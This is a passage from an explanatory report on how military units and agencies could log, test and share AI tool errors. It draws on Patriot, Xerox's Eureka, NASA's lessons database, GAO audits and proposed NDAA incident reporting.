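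The officials who understood the fault did not know how long crews ran their batteries, and the crews, who did know, did not understand the fault. An entry should therefore record how people were using the tool as well as what went wrong, and whoever writes the warning should ask other users how they use the tool. The figure in the warning can be rough. The 20-hour limit is extrapolated from a single measurement, but it would have been good enough for a crew that had passed 100 hours.

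### Noticing and reporting

People tend to notice clumsy sentences and miss fluent falsehoods, so a log that relies on volunteers will mostly contain obvious errors. A unit can correct for this by checking a few randomly chosen outputs each week, however good they look. GenAI.mil users can also put the same request to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to get "a first, second and third opinion", as the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests. If the models give different coordinates for the same bridge, at least one is wrong, but they may all be wrong even when they agree, because a task that one model gets wrong is more likely to trip up the others.

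A shared log fills more slowly when people miss errors or don't report them. The 20 people in the earlier example had a 95 percent chance of meeting a one-in-200 error at least three times within 13 working days. If they notice half of these errors and report a fifth of those, only one in ten reaches the log. The unit then needs 126 working days, or about six months, for the same chance of receiving three reports, and a tool on a 90-day development cycle will have moved on by nearly two versions in that time.

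An error report can be one sentence. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, showed online workers pictures that an image model had got wrong and asked for a short description. They also tried one-word tags, but those left out too much. The best question depended on the tool. For a model that detects eyeglasses, the error is obvious, so they asked why it might have happened, and people mentioned thin frames or a turned head. For a model that writes captions, they asked how the caption was wrong. A Maven unit could ask why its detector might have made an error, and a staff could ask how a language model's summary was wrong.

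The workers did not have to find the errors themselves, so the experiment shows that people can describe errors but not that they notice them. Cabrera and colleagues also expect failure reports to work badly where people cannot judge the tool's input and output. Most people could not explain a failure on raw signal data, although a radiologist could probably explain one on an X-ray.

Fear of blame keeps some reports out of a log. An officer who catches a wrong coordinate looks good reporting it, but one who passed it on to a patrol has to admit a mistake. The second report is more useful because it shows which errors people miss. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop, suggests a channel that removes names so that engineers can describe failures in detail without fear of repercussions.

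When an error report is anonymous, nobody can phone the reporter to ask what the camera angle was. Anonymity also offers little protection in a cell of four, where everyone can guess who wrote the entry. A small unit may do better to have one trusted person receive the reports, ask any questions, and leave the reporter's name out of the log.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because an entry about a detector is most useful with the image attached, and the image may be classified. The Department of Defense cleared GenAI.mil's version of Gemini for controlled unclassified information, so a secret example would have to stay on another network, where many of the model's users would never see it. A unit can split the entry, keeping the example on the secret network and putting a general description where more people can read it. But even the description may be sensitive, because an enemy who learns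 that a detector misses trucks under a certain kind of netting could use more of that netting.

The Israeli recordings show that forces can share such information even across borders, but both forces were defending against the same missiles. A unit with a less urgent problem may find it easier to send nothing.

### Turning reports into a pattern

An engineer can often fix an ordinary program from one good report by following its steps to the faulty code. Cabrera and colleagues point out that a single wrong output from an AI tool may be a one-off, so developers need several reports of the same problem. The researchers built a program that maps the words in such reports, placing related words such as "frames" and "rims" close together. Ten AI practitioners used it to look for patterns in 163 reports about an eyeglass detector. Seven concluded that the detector had trouble with thin, clear or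 missing rims, and five suspected that dark lenses were a problem.

Some were unsure how broad to make a pattern, and one could not decide between "face is obstructed" and the narrower "hair is covering their face". In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers count a failure as new if the remedies for earlier failures would not have dealt with it. In a staff's log, two reports would belong together if the same check would catch both errors. A transposed digit and a coordinate from the wrong sentence could then share an entry, since comparing the summary with the original report reveals either one.

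Li and colleagues also automatically grouped failures from 5,001 real sessions in which people had used AI agents to write software. They used a language model to look for concrete failures in the 1,033 sessions that had scored badly and describe them, then a program to sort the descriptions into 538 categories by similarity. At first, about 15 percent of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The researchers needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that this share had fallen below 10 percent. A unit whose agents fail in such varied ways could keep a careful log for months and still meet many failures missing from it.

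The categories were narrow, with fewer than two failed sessions each on average, and broader ones would have filled up sooner. A unit can estimate how complete its own list is with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that Li and colleagues build on. If people have checked n outputs at random, and N₁ failure patterns have turned up exactly once, then:

$$\text{chance that the next output shows a new pattern} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

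Suppose a staff has checked 400 outputs and found 40 errors, including six patterns seen only once. The chance that the next output shows a new pattern is about 6/400, or 1.5 percent, while the chance of any error is 10 percent. The list therefore covers most of the errors the staff will meet. The formula does not work on volunteered reports, because they are not a random sample. It also ignores how much harm each error does, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own method, so a missing pattern could be one that sends a patrol to the wrong place.

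### Counting the correct outputs

People report errors and hardly ever report correct outputs, so the log alone cannot give the error ratio, which compares the two. Many reports of the same error therefore do not prove that a pattern is real. Twelve reports about coordinates would be alarming if the tool had handled 30 coordinates, but not if it had handled 3,000. One of the ten practitioners did not realize at first that the reports covered only errors. A newcomer who makes the same mistake with a long log might decide that the tool is nearly always wrong.

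To get the missing count, someone can check the next 30 cases that fit a suspected pattern, whether or not they look wrong. The results for an imaginary document assistant might be:

| Suspected pattern | Reports in the log | Wrong among the next 30 cases | Error ratio | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates from running text | 12 | 11 | 0.58 | Warn users |
| Unit abbreviations | 12 | 1 | 0.03 | No warning |
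| Scans of handwritten notes | 3 | 15 | 1.00 | Warn users |

People reported errors with abbreviations as often as errors with coordinates because abbreviations appear in nearly every document. The tool got half of the handwritten notes wrong, but few people had reported this because such notes are rare. A unit that ranked error patterns by the number of reports would have warned people about abbreviations instead of handwritten notes.

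A model can do some of the checking. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an automatic judge screened the sessions, and a more careful method examined a sample to correct for the judge's mistakes. This approach needed 896 careful checks instead of 3,045, but it had to go through 8,943 sessions. That trade-off suits a staff with thousands of saved outputs and little time.

The reporter's explanation also needs testing. People might blame clear frames for the eyeglass detector's errors when the real cause was that everyone in those pictures wore their glasses low on the nose. Cabrera and colleagues let practitioners change one thing in a picture, such as darkening the frames, and run the model again. A staff officer can do the same with text in a minute, by moving a coordinate from a sentence into a table. If the error disappears in each of several attempts, the officer has probably found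 the condition that causes it.

Developers can use a confirmed pattern too. Cabrera and colleagues retrained the eyeglass detector with 673 extra pictures, including many that matched the most common patterns. At almost every training set size, it did better than a version given 644 ordinary extra pictures, though the benefit shrank as the original training set grew. The detector was small even by 2021 standards. Companies that make large language models can repair them in other ways, but they also need to know what is wrong.

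### Xerox's Eureka

The best-known example of a shared log that people used is Xerox's Eureka system, which grew out of research in the 1990s. It let photocopier technicians share repairs in a database. Each entry gave a problem, its cause and a solution. Technicians wrote the entries and experts validated them. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, two of the system's developers, published an account of it in 2002.

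KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* describes technicians in Brazil who were about to replace a customer's $40,000 color copier. In Eureka, they found a tip from a technician in Canada whom they would probably never have met. They replaced a 90-cent connector instead, and the machine worked. Xerox also sent the tip to its manufacturing division, which could then correct the fault at its source.

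According to *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), technicians shared tips out of professional pride rather than for money. Each tip was credited to a particular technician, whose reputation grew as others used it. A military log could combine this with anonymous reporting by naming people who find a fault or a good check and protecting the identity of people who admit that they missed one. A contributor's name should stay on the entry after that person is posted elsewhere, so that they get credit if the warning helps someone a year later and the reader knows whom to call.

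Cox does not dispute that Eureka worked or saved Xerox a lot of money, but argues that the company had an interest in promoting the story and that the database held only part of what technicians knew. The researcher Julian Orr had earlier found that technicians solved difficult problems by telling one another "war stories" about similar machines. These stories were improvised, and many were about the history of one machine or the habits of one customer, which a worldwide database of technical fixes had no place for.

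A log for the whole force would also leave out local faults, because an entry about the farm machinery in one valley would be clutter for nearly everyone else. Each unit therefore needs its own log of local faults.

Eureka also had two advantages that a log of AI errors lacks. A technician with a broken copier knows that something is wrong and has a reason to search for a tip, but an officer reading a fluent but false summary has no reason to open a log. The technician also learns within minutes whether the tip worked, while the officer may never find out.

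### Warnings that nobody has to remember

Users will not look up an error they have not noticed, so the warning has to reach them some other way. The easiest is to add a line to a checklist they already follow. If Patriot crews had changed shifts every eight hours and restarted the computer each time, the range gate would never have shifted by more than about 20 percent. A new crew member could have followed that rule without knowing about the clock error.

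Software can also show a warning on the screen if it can recognize the cases that fit the pattern. For example, it can easily detect a grid coordinate in a summary. The pattern should be narrow and have a high error ratio, or users will soon stop reading the warning. GenAI.mil's present reminder tells users to double-check everything, according to Joint Base San Antonio, so it cannot direct their attention to the outputs that need it most.

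The software could do part of the check by searching the original report for each coordinate in the summary and marking any that do not appear there. This would catch 4512 8830 where the report has 4521 8830. It would miss a summary that gives the patrol's position instead of the smoke's, because both coordinates are in the report. The program should therefore display the original sentence beside the summary, so that the officer can compare them in a few seconds. If it displayed only a green check mark, officers would probably stop comparing the summary with the report.

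A warning on the screen also solves part of the turnover problem, because a replacement who arrives after everyone with experience has left will see it on the first day, while doing the work it applies to. The replacement will not know why the warning is there, so it should link to the log entry and an example.

### When the tool changes

Entries go out of date quickly. DefenseScoop's review of GenAI.mil in spring 2026 noted upgrades to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, only months after the portal opened. An entry from January that reads "Gemini gets coordinates wrong" may have stopped being true by April. The portal also has models from three companies, so every entry has to give the model, the version and the date.

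Old entries also make current ones harder to find. If a unit adds four entries a month and removes none, the log will have 96 after two years, and few newcomers will read that many.

The best way to keep entries current is to turn each one into a test. The unit saves the input and the correct answer, then runs the saved cases on every new version of the tool before people rely on it. The tests should also include some cases the old version got right, because an update can break what used to work.

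| Old version | New version | What the unit should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keep the warning and add the new version number |
| Wrong | Right | Try fresh cases, then withdraw the warning |
| Right | Wrong | Warn everyone at once |
| Right | Right | Nothing |

The cases in the third row are the most dangerous, because experienced users have learned to trust the tool on them. A newcomer who checks everything may be safer for a few weeks than a colleague who has used the tool for a year.

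A language model can give a different answer each time, so the unit should run each case several times. A program can do this overnight, which lets the unit test for errors that would take too many runs to check by hand. To be 95 percent confident that an error which used to occur once in 200 uses has become rarer, the unit needs about 600 correct results in a row. But a program can only grade answers by comparing them with a known answer, such as a coordinate or a paragraph number. A person still has to judge whether a summary leaves out anything important.

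If the vendor has the saved cases, its engineers may fix those and little else. The unit should therefore withhold some cases and add new ones before withdrawing a warning. It can also run last month's real requests through the new version. Li and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Williams and colleagues (2026) to estimate how often known failures will occur by testing a new model on a stream of user interactions before its release.

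A unit should withdraw an entry only after its own copy of the tool has been updated and has passed the test. The Patriot correction took ten days to reach Dhahran, so a crew there that dropped a warning on the day of the release would have done so too early. The unit should keep the saved case after withdrawing the entry, since a later update may bring the fault back.

A unit cannot always rerun a logged failure. Rerunning a detector's failure in a dust storm, for example, requires the original images, and nobody may have saved them. Such an entry needs an expiry date, after which the log shows it as unconfirmed rather than deleting it, because the warning might still be true.

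Units that build their own tools will probably find this hardest. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed 86. Most were well aware that the AI could fail, but their main difficulties included poor methods for monitoring and maintaining it. They were professional developers, so a maintenance officer who builds a readiness tool between other duties is unlikely to do better.

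### What the US military has now

The Department of Defense has planned a shared record of AI failures for at least three years. In November 2023, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* reported that the department was building an "incident repository" as part of a set of responsible AI tools. The repository would collect AI incidents and failures to improve future development, according to Federal News Network, and a separate database would list real-world harms and near harms from AI.

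The repository seems to have either never opened or stayed small. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

Users can still report problems to a tool's developers, as the soldiers using Maven did. The DefenseScoop reviewer thought that GenAI.mil's developers had "clearly listened to user feedback". But these reports help the next user only if the developer fixes the fault or tells people about it. No public source appears to describe an error log that all users of either tool can search.

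A House subcommittee proposed a remedy in May 2026. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a single department-wide program, with an official who collects reports, looks for recurring failures and issues alerts. Service members, civilians and contractors could report. The program would give analysts access to the tools' records and include procedures for classified information. For the most serious problems, it would require a plan to correct them and proof that the department had carried it out before anyone continued using the tool.

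The proposal covers near misses, which is important because a caught error is often the only warning before one gets through. It also asks for non-punitive reporting. Wiley Rein points out that this protection is narrower than it sounds, because the department would promise only not to punish someone "on the basis of that report alone". An officer who reports sending a patrol to the wrong coordinate could still face punishment for sending it.

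The program would exclude many of the errors in a staff's log, such as an invented paragraph number in a routine memo. It covers events that cause harm, break approved limits or materially degrade performance, and near misses that could have done significant harm. The official would also sort reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, the office that runs the tool, or a local unit. The text includes steps for the first two cases but none for local problems, which units are most likely to forget when personnel rotate.

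Other parts of the same bill would require the department to bring new AI models into service quickly, which could make log entries go out of date faster. The bill would also require rapid retesting of AI systems that influence decisions about the use of force. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Saved cases from units' logs would be good material for this assessment because they come from real work.

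By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider bill, but the reporting program was still only a proposal (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Research offers units limited help in the meantime. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers how to set up the institutions for incident reporting but not the operational details.

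A unit can start a log without a law if it has a shared spreadsheet, one person to maintain it, and time for perhaps ten random checks of the tool's outputs a week, or about 500 a year. However, another headquarters with the same tool would learn nothing from the log unless someone sent the entries to an office that serves the whole force.

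## Lessons-learned systems

For decades, armed forces have had offices that collect one unit's experience and pass it on to others. In the US Army, the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) gathered observations from units, looked for causes and trends, and published advice. These offices, their procedures and their databases make up a *lessons-learned system*. Such a system is broader than an error log, which holds entries by users of one tool. It covers everything from drones to blood transfusions and is meant to change how the force trains and fights.

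### From one unit's experience to a change in practice

A U.S. Army regulation lets headquarters order units to submit observations or after-action reports from particular exercises, deployments, tests and experiments (U.S. Army, 2022). The Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS) is a database for sharing such material across the services. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also used it as the central store for its publications.

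On their page about the program, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program*, the chiefs list five phases. An imaginary warning about a detector might pass through them like this:

| Phase | What people do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | A unit reports what it saw | A headquarters reports that its detector missed vehicles in fog |
| Validation | Analysts check whether the report is right and matters elsewhere | They find the same fault at two other headquarters |
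| Resolution | Someone with authority orders a change | A school adds foggy images to its course for operators |
| Evaluation | Observers check whether the change worked | They count how many staffs search foggy images by eye at the next exercise |
| Dissemination | The program tells the rest of the force | Other services find the lesson in JLLIS |

Dissemination comes last on the list, but a unit with a dangerous fault should warn others before the analysts have finished.

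Resolution is probably the hardest phase, because someone outside the lessons office may have to make the change. The Army sorts possible changes into eight categories: doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. For the detector, the fix could be a new course, a repair by the vendor, or a rule about when to switch it off, each controlled by different people. CALL took emerging problems to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, which worked on solutions in all eight categories.

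A lesson is *recorded* when someone writes it down where others can find it, and *applied* when people act differently because of it. Hawley's 1992 paper on Patriot recorded a lesson that the Army had not applied by 2003. The fog warning would count as applied if an analyst who had never met the people who wrote it began searching the images by eye as the fog came in. An office can easily count its recorded lessons, but it has to send observers to find out whether anyone applies them.

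Many lessons can disappear even if every office does fairly well. If four out of five lessons survived each of the five phases, only about a third would survive all five.

### The end of the Army's lessons center

In October 2025, the Army said in an announcement on DVIDS that the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) would keep its name and mission under a reorganized command. Within nine months, the Army had inactivated CALL and another center at the same command and moved many of their people and functions to a new directorate, according to *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026). The directorate has a part for "Transformation and Lessons Learned Management", which Stenson (2026) had announced in June in *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence*.

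The work therefore continues under a name that units may not recognize. The center's old page on DVIDS now has the heading Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Transformation and Lessons Learned Manager*, although the text below it still says that CALL leads the Army's program. The joint program appears to have changed less. The Joint Chiefs' page gives rules from 2021, last amended in April 2024, and still links to JLLIS for people with a military access card.

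The new arrangement could help the Army apply more of what it records. Paul Reese, the directorate's acting director, told Woode that one organization now has "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment". The people who spot a problem can also recommend a remedy and later check whether it worked. Reese thought the full results might take a year or two to show. One early measure of success will be how quickly the directorate can recommend changes to its commanding general. That measure is useful, but it does not show whether anyone in a unit has changed what they do.

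An office can also lose some of its own knowledge when it is reorganized. Some of CALL's people may have known which reports to trust, or which headquarters had already solved a problem. Woode does not say how many of them left.

### The database that NASA managers did not use

The clearest figures on whether people use a lessons database come from NASA. The agency required managers to review its Lessons Learned Information System regularly, according to GAO's *NASA* (2002). But when Congress's auditors surveyed program and project managers in 2001, 27 percent did not know the database existed, and only 17.5 percent had ever applied a lesson from it, Nextgov (2001) reported. That is about one in four of the managers who knew about it.

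About a third of the managers told GAO they had learned of the database from the questionnaire itself or within the previous six months. More managers were dissatisfied than satisfied with how NASA handled lessons.

Only 23 percent had ever contributed anything to the database, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers said they were too busy to submit lessons, and that the database was hard to sift through and did not give them useful ones. They were also reluctant to discuss past mistakes.

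These reasons reinforce one another. People have little reason to search a database with few good entries, and if they never search it, they have little reason to add to it. Searching can also take too long. If a search takes 15 minutes and one in ten finds something useful, finding a useful lesson takes two and a half hours on average. A project manager with years of work ahead might accept that, but a staff officer with a draft order due in an hour will not.

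People who submit lessons have little to gain, because most of the benefit goes to others. An officer who spends an hour writing up a detector's faults three months before a move will probably be gone by the time the lesson is taught in a course. Orders to submit observations can overcome some of this reluctance, but people may then submit whatever satisfies the order, and an officer who fears blame can still leave out the most instructive mistake.

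NASA promised in 2001 to improve how it shared lessons, and it drew up a strategic plan and appointed a management team. Ten years later, NASA's Office of Inspector General found that managers were still not using its lessons database. The office reported in 2012 that NASA monitored its centers' lessons-learned work poorly and had no well-defined strategy for it. It judged the database to be of "diminishing and questionable value".

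NASA had other ways to spread lessons, including training, program reviews and revised guidelines, and the inspectors thought the agency had come to favor some of these over the database. A manager who followed a revised guideline might have applied a lesson without opening the database, so the survey probably understates how much NASA learned. Low use of JLLIS could similarly understate how much an armed force learns, because a school might teach every new operator to test a detector in fog even if none of them has searched the system.

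### Phone calls between the services

GAO found that the Marine Corps recorded its lessons from operating the F-35 fighter on its own website and did not formally share them with the other services, according to HSToday, a security news site. Marine Corps officials said they relied on personal relationships instead, for example by phoning colleagues in the Air Force or Navy. The Defense Department had set up a joint program in 2000 to help the services learn from one another, so GAO recommended that it share the F-35 lessons more widely.

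A phone call has advantages over a database, because the person asking can explain the problem and the person answering can admit a mistake without putting it in writing. But relying on phone calls depends on both people staying in their posts. With 24-month tours, there is a 25 percent chance that both will still be there in a year. Even if their successors find the phone number, they may not know what to ask.

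GAO's finding covered one aircraft and does not show how often the services share lessons about other equipment. AI tools make sharing lessons more urgent because several services now use the same ones. A Marine headquarters that has just received Maven accounts could learn a lot from an Army corps that has used the system for years, if someone at the headquarters knows whom to contact.

### What four agencies failed to record about buying AI

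GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, has since looked at whether agencies collect lessons about AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), its auditors examined 13 purchases in depth and also read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Four of the 13 purchases were at the Defense Department, including Maven, and the others were at Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government.

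None of the four agencies was collecting lessons systematically. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share what they knew about buying AI through an online repository. Officials at all four said they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons. They also said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

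The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the project in January 2023 because the software did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials did not write down what they learned, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

GAO's one recommendation to each agency was to change its policies to require officials to collect lessons systematically and send them to the repository. All four agencies agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

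NASA's experience gives some reason to doubt this remedy. NASA required its managers to review its database, but they mostly ignored it. A requirement to contribute may fill the new repository, but buyers will consult it only if they can quickly find something that helps with their current contract. Standard contract clauses might meet that need, because a buyer can copy one in a minute. Officials told GAO they would welcome clauses that agencies had already checked.

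These lessons are mostly about buying AI rather than about its errors. For instance, Maven's managers learned that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because their early contracts lacked clear requirements. They are adding measures of model performance to later contracts. An analyst cannot learn from this whether a detector works in snow. But better contracts could help users indirectly, for example by requiring vendors to report performance for each kind of weather and to tell every unit about known faults.

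One of GAO's examples was a failure pattern in a model that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, used to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters. Officials noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document any of this.

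GAO warned that FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without hearing about the problem. The people who knew about the errors had told the only party that could fix them but had left nothing for the next user. Military units have the same problem on a larger scale. FEMA had extended its use of the vendor by 12 months, but by February 2026 Homeland Security reported that it had retired the tool. A note about dwelling types might therefore have been useful only briefly, but it would still be worth telling whoever buys the replacement what to expect in unfamiliar regions.

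GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover different kinds of AI and contracts, so they do not show how common each problem is. The finding about policy is firmer because the auditors checked the agencies' written rules as well as interviewing officials.

### Seven empty posts at the Pentagon

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's adoption of AI, including Responsible AI, its approach to making the technology safe and trustworthy. One of its branches plans to collect broader lessons about AI from responsible-AI tools and practices and share them across the department, officials said in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026.

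In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reported that the department had filled only three of its 10 authorized responsible-AI posts as of February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured.

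That same February, the department reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each of the three people. With all ten posts filled, there would have been about 38 each. These figures exaggerate the burden, because the services and agencies do most of the oversight themselves. The vacancies also do not show how many people work in the branch that plans to collect lessons. But three people are unlikely to have much time to help a distant headquarters work out whether odd outputs from its AI tools form a pattern.

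A council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that time. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while setting up their own oversight. The council has met again since, but GAO warned that it could lapse once more because it has no charter that defines roles or how often it meets. GAO recommended a charter and action on the staffing shortage, and the department agreed to both.

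Some units may have nothing to report because nobody is watching for errors. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a headquarters would do much of its targeting work. Ten answers cannot represent all 378 uses, but each of these gaps would prevent a lesson from reaching the discovery phase.

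### Annual lessons and 90-day software

Even a well-staffed lessons office may publish too slowly for software that changes every few months. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY25 MCTP Key Observations* (2026) is a yearly collection from the Mission Command Training Program, which runs exercises for headquarters staffs. Fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 through September 2025, and the collection's cover went online on 20 February 2026. An observation made midway through the fiscal year would have been about 11 months old by then, and a tool on Maven's 90-day cycle would have had three or four updates since.

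How much this matters depends on how often updates repair the fault. If each update has a probability p of repairing it, the chance that a warning is still true after d days is roughly:

$$P = (1 - p)^{d/90}$$

The repair rates below are invented. The first might suit a particular fault that developers know about, and the second might suit a broad tendency, such as poor performance in unfamiliar conditions.

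| Date of observation | Age on 20 February 2026 | Still true if 25% of updates repair the fault | Still true if 5% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 October 2024 | 507 days | 20% | 75% |
| 1 April 2025 | 325 days | 35% | 83% |
| 30 September 2025 | 143 days | 63% | 92% |

An annual collection is a reasonable place to record the broad ways an AI tool tends to fail. But most warnings about particular faults from the first half of the year would be out of date before anyone read them, and would lead readers to check outputs that were now correct.

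The Army also had faster channels. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (2026) carried news from three large training centers and summaries of recent articles. But it too came out on 20 February, and it covered a quarter that had ended on 31 December. An observation from the middle of that quarter would have been 97 days old at publication, slightly more than one full cycle. These dates show only how long public distribution took, since units may have seen some observations earlier in JLLIS or heard them from the observers during the exercise.

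Updates to language models are harder to plan around, because the companies that make the models decide when to release new versions. GenAI.mil's version of Gemini changed within months of the portal's opening. A yearly report on its errors would probably describe a model that many readers could no longer use.

Lessons offices could therefore leave faults of a single version to units' error logs and concentrate on advice that outlasts updates. For example, a note that version 4.2 misses trucks in fog belongs in a log, while advice to test each new version of a detector on images from the expected weather before relying on it could stay in a course for years. An office that receives logs from many units can also see more easily than any single unit which faults keep returning after repairs.

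Some such advice may already exist out of public view. The eight newest publications on CALL's old page date from February to April 2026 and cover subjects such as drone crews, blood products and energy supply in Ukraine. None of their short descriptions mentions an AI tool. But this is a small sample, and a lesson about how a targeting tool fails would more likely be stored in JLLIS or on a classified network.

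### Searching the archive with AI

AI could make old lessons easier to find. NASA's managers complained that their database was hard to sift through, and a search for "fog" in an ordinary database will miss an entry that says "poor visibility". A language model can match the two by meaning. *A vision on the potential of AI in human expert input* (de Boer, Eden and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the Dutch research organization TNO, NATO and the US Navy, considers how AI could help experts enter and label military lessons. NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) presented work on AI for lessons learned at a conference in May 2026.

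Better labels would help with one of the reasons people gave for not using NASA's database. They would not reduce fear of blame, and they would help only a little with lack of time unless the AI also drafted the entry from reports the unit had already written.

A search tool that summarizes lessons might also merge two of them, or leave out a version number and so present a warning about an old detector as current. Users can catch these errors if the original entry appears beside the summary, with its date and the version of the AI tool it describes.

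A missed entry is harder to notice, because the user sees only an empty result. To find out how often searches miss entries, a staff could search for ten lessons it knows are in the archive, using different words from the entries, and repeat the test after each update.

Suppose that three units have seen a fault and each had a 23 percent chance of reporting it, a figure borrowed from the share of NASA managers who had ever entered a lesson. The archive then has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one entry about the fault. If the search tool misses three in ten existing lessons, there is still a 26 percent chance that the archive contains an entry when a search finds nothing. An officer who finds nothing should not conclude that the AI tool is safe to rely on, and would do well to call another unit that uses it.
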